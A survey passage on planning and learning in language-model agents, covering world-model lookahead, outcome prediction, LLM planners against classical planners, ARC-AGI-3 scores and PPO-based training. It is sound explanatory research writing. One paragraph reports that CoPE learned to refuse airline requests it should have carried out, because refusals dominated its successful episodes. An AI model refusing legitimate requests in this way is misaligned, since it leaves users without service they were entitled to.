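| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as world model | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B as world model | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as world model | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Tree search on real pages | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |

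Predicting the results of actions seems to have contributed to WebDreamer's gain, beyond any benefit from reconsidering the candidates before choosing one. When the researchers had GPT-4o grade the actions without imagining their results, performance improved a little, but much less than with the full method. The gain on Mind2Web-Live is only about five tasks, and is less certain than the other gains.

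Dreamer-7B is the small model Qwen2-VL-7B, trained further on 3.1 million recorded web interactions. To produce this data, a program clicked and typed on web pages largely at random, and a larger model described what changed each time. Without this training, the small model's predictions did not help the agent on two of the three sets. A poor simulator can therefore give an agent no advantage over acting immediately, even when a strong model proposes and grades the actions.

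On Online-Mind2Web, horizons of two and three steps still beat the reactive agent but did worse than a horizon of one. To simulate a second step, the model has to propose an action on a page that it has only predicted, and it tended to propose whatever would complete the task, whether or not the page offered that action. All the branches then received fairly good grades, so the grades no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

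### When lookahead is worth its cost

On VisualWebArena, the reactive agent took about 70 to 90 seconds per task, depending on the website. WebDreamer, which simulates the outcomes of actions before choosing one, took about 180 to 230 seconds. The tree search, which tries actions on the real website, took 750 to 970 seconds. WebDreamer made roughly as many real clicks as the reactive agent, while the tree search made nearly three times as many.

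Trying the actions for real gave the highest success rate, so an agent that can undo its actions and has enough time gains little from imagining them. Imagined lookahead is better when a wrong action has serious or permanent consequences and the model can predict the next state reasonably well. If mistakes do little harm, like opening the wrong cupboard in ALFWorld, the agent can just act, because the result it observes is always accurate. A simulator's prediction is only a guess when the next state depends on information the agent doesn't have, such as what is inside the cupboard.

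*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents decide for themselves when to look ahead by calling a world model. Many rarely did, even when it would have helped, and larger or more capable models called it even less. When agents did call it, they often simulated only one possible future, or overrode the simulation with their own overconfident reasoning. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), the agent adjusts how many steps it imagines according to the goal and its estimated progress, either through a prompt or after reinforcement learning.

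### Training the agent to predict outcomes

Simulating at every step is slow, so several groups instead train the policy itself to predict the results of its actions. After training, the agent acts without simulating.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from expert demonstrations. Behavioral cloning on these has a known weakness: the agent never sees what happens after an action that the expert didn't take. At each state in a demonstration, the researchers therefore have the agent propose several other actions, run them and record the results. On a flight-booking site, one of these results might be the error message that follows an invalid date. Training then has two stages. The model first learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, by minimizing

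L = −Σ log p(next state | state, action)

It then learns to imitate the expert's actions as usual. Neither stage uses rewards. The second stage continues training the same network, so what the network learned about outcomes can influence its choice of actions.

This improved on imitation alone in all eight environments and for all three models tested (3 to 8 billion parameters). With the 8-billion-parameter model, success rose from 80.5% to 85.9% on ALFWorld and from 47.3% to 58.6% on WebShop. In ALFWorld rooms unlike those in training, the gain was larger, from 63.3% to 78.1%. On a set of search questions, the gains were only 1 to 3 points, probably because the free-form queries and results are harder to predict.

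In a second version of the method, the model uses the same recorded results to compare what followed the expert's action with what followed its own, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to write such an explanation before acting. On WebShop, this version scored 58.2%, about the same as predicting states. On a travel-planning test with many constraints, it scored 32.2%, compared with 25.0% for predicting states and 17.2% for imitation alone.

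The explanations helped only when the model could see the actions' results while writing them. When it explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on those explanations lowered WebShop success from 47.3% to 25.0%. Forcing the imitation-trained model to reason at length before acting reduced success to 0%. The demonstrations contained no reasoning, so this model had never learned to reason before acting.

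The method has the same requirement as LATS, but only during training. Researchers must be able to return to an expert state to try several actions from it, and those actions must be safe to run.

Outcome prediction also works alongside reinforcement learning. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, produced higher final scores in three environments when it started from Zhang and colleagues' models than when it started from models trained only by imitation.

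Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, question whether outcomes are the right thing to predict, because most of the text on a web page is irrelevant to the next decision, and when a model learns to predict pages, most of its training goes to that text. Their method, CoPE, trains the agent to forecast its own actions instead. From each point in a successful episode, it learns to write the next three actions it took, without seeing the observations in between. This training runs alongside GRPO. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

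| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 90.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Next-state prediction first, then GRPO (RWML) | 92.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| GRPO with next-observation prediction (ECHO) | 94.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| GRPO with action forecasts (CoPE) | 95.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |

Predicting observations during reinforcement learning helped in all three environments, while predicting states only before reinforcement learning made little difference. Forecasting actions did best, though it beat ECHO by only one point on ALFWorld. As with WebDreamer, a short horizon worked better than a long one. Forecasting two actions beyond the current one gave the highest score on ScienceWorld, and forecasting four was slightly worse because distant actions depend on observations the agent hasn't made yet.

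The agent no longer writes the forecasts when it acts, so they add no computation at that stage. To test whether the policy had learned the information in them, Yu and colleagues trained a separate forecaster and used it to help choose among eight candidate actions. This raised the success rate of a partly trained GRPO agent from 62.5% to 70.0%, but CoPE's went from 73.5% to 73.0%, which suggests that its policy already contained the information.

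CoPE learns only from successful episodes, which caused it to do poorly on part of a customer-service test. In the airline section, the right response to 38% of the requests was to leave the database unchanged, so an agent could often succeed by refusing. Early in training, the agent succeeded on these requests 52% of the time, compared with 9% for requests that required a change. Refusals therefore made up most of the successful episodes, and the agent learned to refuse requests that it should have carried out. Its success rate in the airline section was 16.2%, compared with 26.2% for GRPO. In the retail section, where doing nothing was rarely the right response, CoPE reached 29.4%, compared with 17.5% for GRPO.

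## Planning without an added search procedure, from Blocksworld to ARC-AGI-3

RAP added a search algorithm to its language model because the model could rarely write a correct plan in one attempt. By 2026 the strongest models could often write correct plans of a hundred steps or more on their own. This evidence is unusually firm because a short program can check a plan of any length for a formally described task.

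### How a program checks a plan

The usual language for such descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file defines the kinds of facts that can be true in the domain and the actions available. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In Blocksworld, unstacking block A from block B requires that A is on B, nothing is on A and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds A and nothing is on B. A second file gives one task's objects, starting state and goal.

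A validator, of which the standard one is called VAL, goes through a plan as follows:

1. It starts from the list of facts in the task file.
2. It looks up the preconditions of the next action. If any of them is missing from the list, it rejects the plan.
3. It removes the facts that the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and returns to step 2.
4. After the last action, it accepts the plan if every goal condition is on the list.

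*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) includes a small solved problem in its prompt. Block A sits on B, B sits on C, and D stands alone. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. The plan is to unstack A, put it down, unstack B, stack it on D, pick up C and stack it on A. The validator accepts all six actions. If the plan skipped putting A down, the validator would reject it at the next action, because unstacking B requires an empty hand.

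The validator doesn't have to choose between actions, so the time it takes grows only with the length of the plan. Finding a plan is much harder. Programs called classical planners search through possible states to find one, and any plan they return is valid. A language model's plan may be invalid, and the model may also fail to find a plan when one exists.

### The argument that language models cannot plan

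*PlanBench*, the standard planning test for language models since 2022, uses small problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. In RAP's experiments, early models that wrote plans without search did badly even on problems of this size.

Language models did far worse when researchers replaced "stack", "clear" and the names of the blocks with unrelated or random words, which left the structure of the problem unchanged. Some early models could not solve a single renamed task. Renaming does not affect a classical planner, because it never uses the meaning of a name. This test is a stricter version of the synonym test that Verma and colleagues ran on ReAct, and it supports the same suspicion that the models were recalling familiar text about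 stacking blocks.

The researchers who built PlanBench concluded that language models cannot simulate how actions change a state and rely on approximate retrieval instead. In 2024 a group led by Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the ReAct critique, proposed a system design based on this conclusion. As Bohnet and colleagues summarize it, the group argued that a language model lacks an internal world model, so it cannot produce correct plans by itself but can still help a planning system. In the group's framework, LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes a plan, external programs check it, and the model revises it until it passes. DEPS has a similar loop, but its agent learns of a mistake only when a step fails in the game, while LLM-Modulo's external programs find mistakes before the plan is carried out.

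### A test on 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues compared language models with classical planners in 2025 and extended the comparison to Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that none could have been in a model's training data. The tasks are much larger than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

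Each model received the two PDDL files, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes, such as using actions the domain doesn't contain. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write a search program and run it. VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

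The models then attempted all the tasks again with every name replaced by a random string. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest classical planner in the test, had won the competition's category for planners that have to find good plans but don't have to prove them optimal.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
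|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
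| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-3.5 solved no tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none when the names were disguised. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, an older classical planner that solved 204 and was the usual baseline in earlier studies of language models.

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is too small to establish that it is the better planner. With one attempt per task, scores vary by several tasks for no clear reason. For example, an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's strength is also concentrated in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat a pattern of actions many times. It trailed Scorpion Maidu in four domains, and in Rovers it solved only about half as many tasks. Choosing the best of the three classical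 planners for each domain would solve at least 253 tasks, while choosing the best language model for each domain would solve 247.

Even so, the results contradict the old finding. By the first section's calculation of compounding errors, an agent that cannot repair its mistakes needs about 99.65% accuracy per step to finish a 200-step plan half the time. The language models produced several valid plans longer than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for the elevator.

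### Names and recognition

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, depended least on names. It solved 6% fewer tasks when the names were disguised, compared with 12% fewer for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1.

Disguising a domain may not hide it, though. Corrêa and colleagues found from the reasoning shown by Gemini's API that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain from its structure alone, for example recognizing a grid on which something pushes boxes as Sokoban. It consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four. On the domains it recognized, it could have drawn on similar problems from its training.

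The scores suggest that recognizing a domain helped little, if at all. Disguise lowered Gemini's total by 7 both in the four domains it recognized (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognized (from 141 to 134). The test cannot rule out that Gemini reused a familiar method without naming the domain, but that is close to what one would want from a planner.

Names still made the work easier. Gemini wrote substantially longer reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

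### The cost

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues say the energy and time required differ by orders of magnitude, and they consider this decisive for practical planning. If a task is already written in PDDL, there is little reason to give it to a language model. Language models have an advantage on tasks that nobody has formalized, but VAL cannot check plans for those tasks.

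### What remains of the argument

Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot produce correct plans by themselves no longer holds, but his case for external checking is as strong as before. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without a validator its user could not have told those answers from the 245 correct ones. A classical planner usually fails by running out of time or memory, so its user knows that it has failed. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL only to grade the plans and did not return its error messages to the models, so their experiment does not show how much higher a full LLM-Modulo loop would have scored.

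Plan length is a further weakness. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Pro had to build one tower from chosen blocks buried in other towers. They designed most of the problems so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

shortest plan = 2 × (blocks lying on top of the chosen blocks) + 2 × (chosen blocks − 1)

Each block in the way takes two actions, to lift it and put it on the table. Each block in the goal stack except the lowest takes another two, to pick it up and stack it. In the easiest of the mixed problems, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lie on block 3 and three on block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

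The next table compares Gemini with LAMA on four kinds of problem, each running from easy to extremely hard.

| Kind of problem | Number | LAMA, valid | LAMA, shortest | Gemini 3 Pro, valid | Gemini 3 Pro, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen block, ever taller towers | 48 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| More towers, one chosen block in each | 43 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Height, towers and chosen blocks all increasing | 33 | 7 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
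| More towers, two chosen blocks in each | 50 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 5 |

Bohnet and colleagues emphasize that Gemini's plan lengths stay close to the theoretical optimum on problems where classical planners fail. Only 61 of Gemini's 174 plans were valid, though those were often the shortest possible. The comparison favors Gemini because the classical planners had only 60 seconds per problem. In the other study, the classical planner LAMA had 30 minutes and solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld tasks, some of them very large. The first three kinds of problem also need no search, because a program that clears each chosen block in turn and then builds the tower would always find the shortest plan.

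Gemini seems to use much the same procedure. Its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per step. It would probably grow faster if the model were comparing many alternative plans. Google's summaries of the reasoning also list the blocks to remove from each tower, in order. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model simulates the task step by step, which would count against the claim that it has no internal world model. However, they saw only summaries and did not test whether changing the reasoning would change the plan.

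In the last row of the table, each tower has two chosen blocks, and the simple procedure no longer gives the shortest plan. The shortest plan moves some of these blocks straight onto the new tower without first putting them on the table. Gemini found the shortest plan for only 5 of these 50 problems, and its other valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. With eight towers, LAMA found the shortest plan, which had 84 actions, while Gemini's had 110. Gemini might also have trouble with Sokoban because it relies on a fixed procedure, since pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, but neither study tested this.

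Gemini's failures are a good reason to use validators. Some were easy to spot, such as a 16-step plan for a problem that required 1,614 steps. But at least ten of the rejected plans for the tall towers had the optimal number of actions and still contained a mistake. A person reading a list of 665 moves would be unlikely to find the mistake.

The failures also did not start at a clear level of difficulty. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the same problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks. Gemini solved 14 of the 33 mixed problems in this form, compared with 16 in the original. It failed on the 22-step problem that it had solved with blocks, but solved a 1,284-step problem that it had failed with blocks.

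### Games whose rules the agent must discover

All of these tasks come with a complete and correct description of every action. An agent in an unfamiliar building or program has to find out what its actions do. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, tests this ability. The two-dimensional, turn-based games come without instructions. After each action, the agent receives a text version of the new frame and the number of the current level. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then plan.

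In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can test a plan only by taking actions in the game, and its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with a human baseline. An agent that finds the solution only after many trial actions therefore gets little credit. People can solve all the games, but they also waste moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

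At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The table shows the official scores since then. The standard setup is the same for all companies' models, while the adapted setup uses features of each company's own interface.

| Model | Scores reported (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
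|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on November 18. The last three rows come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), an account of the foundation's results for the year.

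Astra seems to have done well partly by writing down the rules it discovered. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the September model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. In one game it recorded the level, a hub's orientation, the lengths of several mechanisms and what each control did. These notes do much the same job as a PDDL file, except that Astra had to infer their contents from play. On 96% of the levels it used fewer actions than the median human tester. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but cautioned that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

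### What the adapted setup changed

The two setups differ in what they keep in the model's context. A reasoning model writes a long private trace of its thinking before each move. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that the official program discarded this trace after every action. The context still held past moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The program also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so early moves gradually disappeared too.

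Suppose an agent presses a blue switch, sees a blue door open, and infers that switches control doors of the same color, so it should look for a red switch next. If it records only "pressed switch, door opened", it has to work out the rule again on the next turn. ReAct keeps every thought in the context for later steps. The official program had removed that feature for models that write their thoughts privately.

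OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary when the conversation grows too long. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so the separate contribution of each change is unknown.

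According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both its standard setup, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects, and its "Provider Adapter", which preserves the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

The standard score is better for comparing models, and the widely quoted jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% mixes the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like figures are 7.8% and 62.7%. The adapted score is more informative about whether a language model can explore and plan in a game it has never seen. The adapter adds no search algorithm and no information about the games. It uses documented features available to any developer and lets the model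 keep work it has already done.

At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's adapted run also cost less than its standard run, $17,332 compared with $26,098. Increasing the reasoning before each move from medium effort to the maximum raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7% in the standard setup, while the score in the adapted setup stayed between 98.4% and 99.9%. A model apparently needs long reasoning before each move only when it has to rebuild its understanding every turn instead of continuing from its earlier conclusions.

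TNW reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none", which complicates this explanation. If the model wrote no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve, and the benefit must have come mainly from a better record of the game. The model may also have reasoned in its visible replies. The approach that won the paper prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition fits the idea that a better record helps. Faisal describes it as giving a model the complete history of what it saw and did, and letting it search that history with code.

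## Training the policy by trial and error (GLAM)

The models that played ARC-AGI-3 kept what they learned about a game in their context, and their weights stayed the same. In GLAM (Grounded Language Models), a language model plays a text game, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its weights to make commands that earned rewards more likely. When Carta and colleagues introduced GLAM in 2023, the model wrote no reasoning before it acted, so the reward affected only the probabilities of six commands. This makes the effect of training easy to follow.

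### The policy gradient

A policy gradient method lets the policy act, checks how well each action turned out, and changes the policy's weights accordingly. The direction of the change is

average of [advantage × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the chosen action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The update moves the weights in this direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

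Suppose a policy gives "turn left" a probability of 0.5, "turn right" 0.3 and "go forward" 0.2. The agent goes forward, and the result is better than expected, with an advantage of 0.5. If the probabilities come from a softmax, the gradient raises the chosen action's score in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. It lowers the scores of the other two in proportion to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Changing the scores by these amounts gives "turn left" a probability of 0.41, "turn right" 0.27 and "go forward" 0.32. In a neural network, the same weights produce the scores for every situation, so the update also changes what the agent does in other situations.

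The advantage requires an expectation to compare the outcome with. A value function V supplies it by predicting the return from each state, and training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the returns. The usual calculation starts with how much the outlook improved in one step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If V was 0.5 before the agent turned toward its target and 0.7 afterwards, with no reward yet and γ = 0.99, δ is 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.19. The turn gets some credit even though the episode isn't over. Generalized advantage estimation then adds the later improvements, with decreasing weight:

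advantageₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ = 0, the sum includes only the current step, and when λ = 1, it equals the observed return minus V(sₜ). GLAM uses 0.99, so it relies mostly on what happened in the episode.

### PPO's clipped update

Collecting episodes is slow, so it is tempting to update the policy several times on the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing this with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy so much that it ruins it. Their algorithm, PPO, compares the new policy with the one that collected the data, using the ratio

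ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

and maximizes the average of

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2 and the advantage of 0.5 from the example, the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as the probability of going forward rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Beyond 0.24 it stays at 0.6, so the jump to 0.32 increases the objective no more than a rise to 0.24 does. For an action with a negative advantage, lowering the probability stops increasing the objective once the ratio reaches 0.8.

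Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If an action with an advantage of −0.5 has become 1.5 times as likely, the unclipped term is −0.75 and the clipped term is −0.6. The objective uses the lower value, −0.75, so training still pushes the action's probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The second average is negative because of one task, on which the unclipped version did far worse than random. Researchers still treat the clipped objective as the reference point, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as background to its own method.

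### GLAM step by step

Carta and colleagues applied PPO to Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters and training in following instructions. It played BabyAI-Text, the grid world described in words. At each turn:

1. The program writes a prompt with the six possible commands, the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions. A goal might be "go to the green ball", and an observation might include "You see a green ball 3 steps forward".
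2. The language model scores each command by the probability of its tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into a policy.
3. The program draws a command at random according to these probabilities. Unlikely commands therefore get an occasional trial, which is how the agent finds out whether they work.
4. The game carries out the command and returns a new observation and a reward.

The reward is 0 until the agent completes the task. If it finishes on step N of at most H, it receives 1 − 0.9 × N/H, so finishing halfway to the limit earns 0.55. (During training, the researchers multiplied all rewards by 20.)

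PPO also needs a value function, so Carta and colleagues attached a small network, called a value head, that takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs one number. The agent played in 32 rooms in parallel. After 40 steps in each, the program updated the language model and the value head together in four passes over the resulting 1,280 steps, with ε = 0.2.

Scoring the commands as text lets the agent use what the model already learned about phrases like "turn left". Replacing this scoring with a new output layer that has one output per command would be simpler and use less compute, because the model would process each prompt once instead of six times. But on a navigation task, the pretrained model with such a layer needed about 250,000 steps to overtake networks with no pretraining.

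### Rewards from the environment and from people

Chatbot developers had already used PPO to train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward. Carta and colleagues point to two differences. GLAM's reward comes directly from the task instead of a learned model, and its agent isn't given the rules of its environment. When a chatbot writes a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, whereas "go forward" in BabyAI-Text may bring new objects into view or do nothing because of a wall.

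The game's reward always correctly records whether the agent reached the ball, whereas a learned reward can misrepresent what people want, and a policy trained on it may exploit the error. But the game's reward provides little information, because an agent that fetches the right key and then runs out of time receives the same 0 as one that spins in place.

### Results in BabyAI-Text

The agents trained on a mixture of five types of tasks: going to an object, picking one up, putting one next to another, picking one up and then going to another, and unlocking a door. Each room also contained eight irrelevant objects. Flan-T5 with GLAM succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps, or about 195 updates, and in 90% after about 600,000 steps.

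The same architecture without pretraining was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. The comparison is imperfect because this baseline kept the pretrained word embeddings and used a new output layer for the commands. It was still the fairer choice, since an unpretrained network that had to score commands as text learned nothing useful in the time available. A small conventional agent that read text also stayed below 20%, while another that received the grid as numbers almost reached 40%.

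Before GLAM, with pretraining alone, Flan-T5 succeeded in 11% of test episodes, compared with 15% for random commands. Its pretrained knowledge helped mainly by narrowing down what to try. From the start, the model gave high probabilities to the navigation commands when the goal was to go somewhere, and adding three useless commands ("sleep", "do nothing" and "think") did not slow its learning. A version with 80 million parameters learned far less than the one with 780 million.

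Success varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The trained agent mastered going to objects and picking them up, but it succeeded in only about 20% of the tasks that required picking up one object and going to another, and it found no reliable way to unlock doors. The reported test average is 89%, but if all five task types had counted equally, 20% on one of them would have limited the average to 84%, even with perfect scores on the rest. Carta and colleagues explain that the agent finishes easy tasks sooner, so the parallel rooms produce more episodes of them.

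Rewards can also override the ordinary meaning of words. In one experiment, the researchers swapped two commands, so that "turn left" turned the agent right and vice versa. The agent did worse at the very start, then learned about as fast as usual. In the Minecraft experiments with XENON, by contrast, a model with fixed weights kept choosing actions that contradicted the record of failures in its prompt.

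### Learning online or by imitation

Carta and colleagues also compared GLAM with behavioral cloning on the task of going to an object. All three agents in the table started from Flan-T5. The GLAM agent trained for 400,000 steps, and each cloned agent learned from 400,000 recorded steps.

| Training | Familiar objects | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| GLAM | 82% | 74% |
| Cloning the GLAM agent | 69% | 70% |
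| Cloning a scripted bot that always succeeds | 73% | 63% |

The model trained to imitate the perfect bot failed in more than a quarter of the episodes, probably because the bot's recordings never show what happens after a mistake. This is a common weakness of cloning. An agent that learns online makes mistakes during training and has to recover from them.

The evidence for this advantage is modest. Each result comes from two training runs, and on familiar objects the error ranges for GLAM (±2 points) and the bot's clone (±7 points) just touch. The clones were also trained in a single pass over their data, at a much higher learning rate than PPO, which used each batch four times. More careful cloning might have narrowed the gap.

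### What carried over to new situations

After training, the researchers changed parts of the game without any further training.

| Change | GLAM | Random commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 15% |
| Unfamiliar nouns ("chair" for "key") | 87% | 15% |
| Invented names ("faze dax" for "red key") | 88% | 15% |
| Synonyms for the commands ("move ahead" for "go forward") | 12% | 15% |
| New combination: pick up one object, then another | 12% | 5% |
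| Going to an object, with commands in French | 15% | 30% |
| Going to an object, entirely in French | 2% | 30% |

Carta and colleagues report a 13% drop for invented names in the main text, but the appendix figures shown here differ by only one point. Either way, the agent had learned to use positions such as "2 steps left" regardless of what the object was called.

The trained agent scored 12% when its commands were replaced with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward". Carta and colleagues argue that training still improved its grasp of the synonyms, because the untrained model had scored even lower. But choosing commands at random scores 15%, so the trained agent had no useful skill with the synonyms. Its low score on the new combination is less surprising, because it had never mastered the two-part tasks it trained on.

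In French the agent did much worse than chance. An agent that moves at random often reaches an object in a small room, but one that strongly prefers a wrong command may stay stuck in one spot. Training didn't help, but it didn't cause the failure either, since Flan-T5 scored 3% in French before training.

The layout of the prompt can matter as much as the names of the commands. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained agents on one layout and tested them on others that gave the same information in a different order, inside tags, or as ordinary prose. In a text game about household tasks, two sizes of Flan-T5 had success rates above 90% on the layout used in training, up from at most 45% before training. Success dropped significantly on the other layouts. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt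 overfitting and conclude that the training made only superficial changes to the model.

The remedy adds a term to the PPO objective that penalizes the model when its internal representations of the same situation presented in two layouts are further apart than its representations of two different situations. The agent still played with only one layout during training, but it did better on the others and answered more questions about the environment correctly.

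### Long commands and TWOSOME

GLAM scores a command by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which favors short commands. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token command scores 0.5² = 0.25 and a four-token command scores 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. After a softmax over the logs of these scores, the agent picks the shorter command 80% of the time.

BabyAI-Text largely avoids the problem because its commands have similar lengths. In a kitchen, an agent may have to choose between "serve the dish" and the longer "pick up the tomato". Training could in principle correct the bias, but an agent that rarely tries a long command has few chances to discover that it works.

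Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, introduced a method called TWOSOME that corrects the scores before the softmax. One version divides by the number of tokens:

score(a) = log P(a | p) / number of tokens in a

In the example, both commands now score log 0.5, and the agent picks each half the time.

This version overcorrects when a word has several tokens. The model splits "chop" into "ch", with a probability of 0.1, and "op", which is almost certain after "ch" at 0.95. The whole word has a probability of 0.095, but taking the geometric mean over its two tokens raises this to √0.095 ≈ 0.31. A one-token word with a probability of 0.1 stays at 0.1. Tan and colleagues therefore prefer to divide the log-probability by the number of words, which leaves "chop" at 0.095.

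A LLaMA-7B agent was trained on two salad recipes in the cooking game Overcooked and two chores in VirtualHome. With word normalization, it learned the best policy in all four tasks. Without normalization, it learned quickly at first, but its performance suddenly collapsed in three of them. Token normalization was more stable but slower in Overcooked.

One chore was to watch television with a snack. An agent carrying both milk and chips has no free hand to switch on the television, so it had to learn by trial to put something down first. The agent trained to heat a pancake also completed this chore in 97% of episodes without having practiced it, while the untrained model almost never did. This transfer is much better than GLAM's, although the two chores share many commands.

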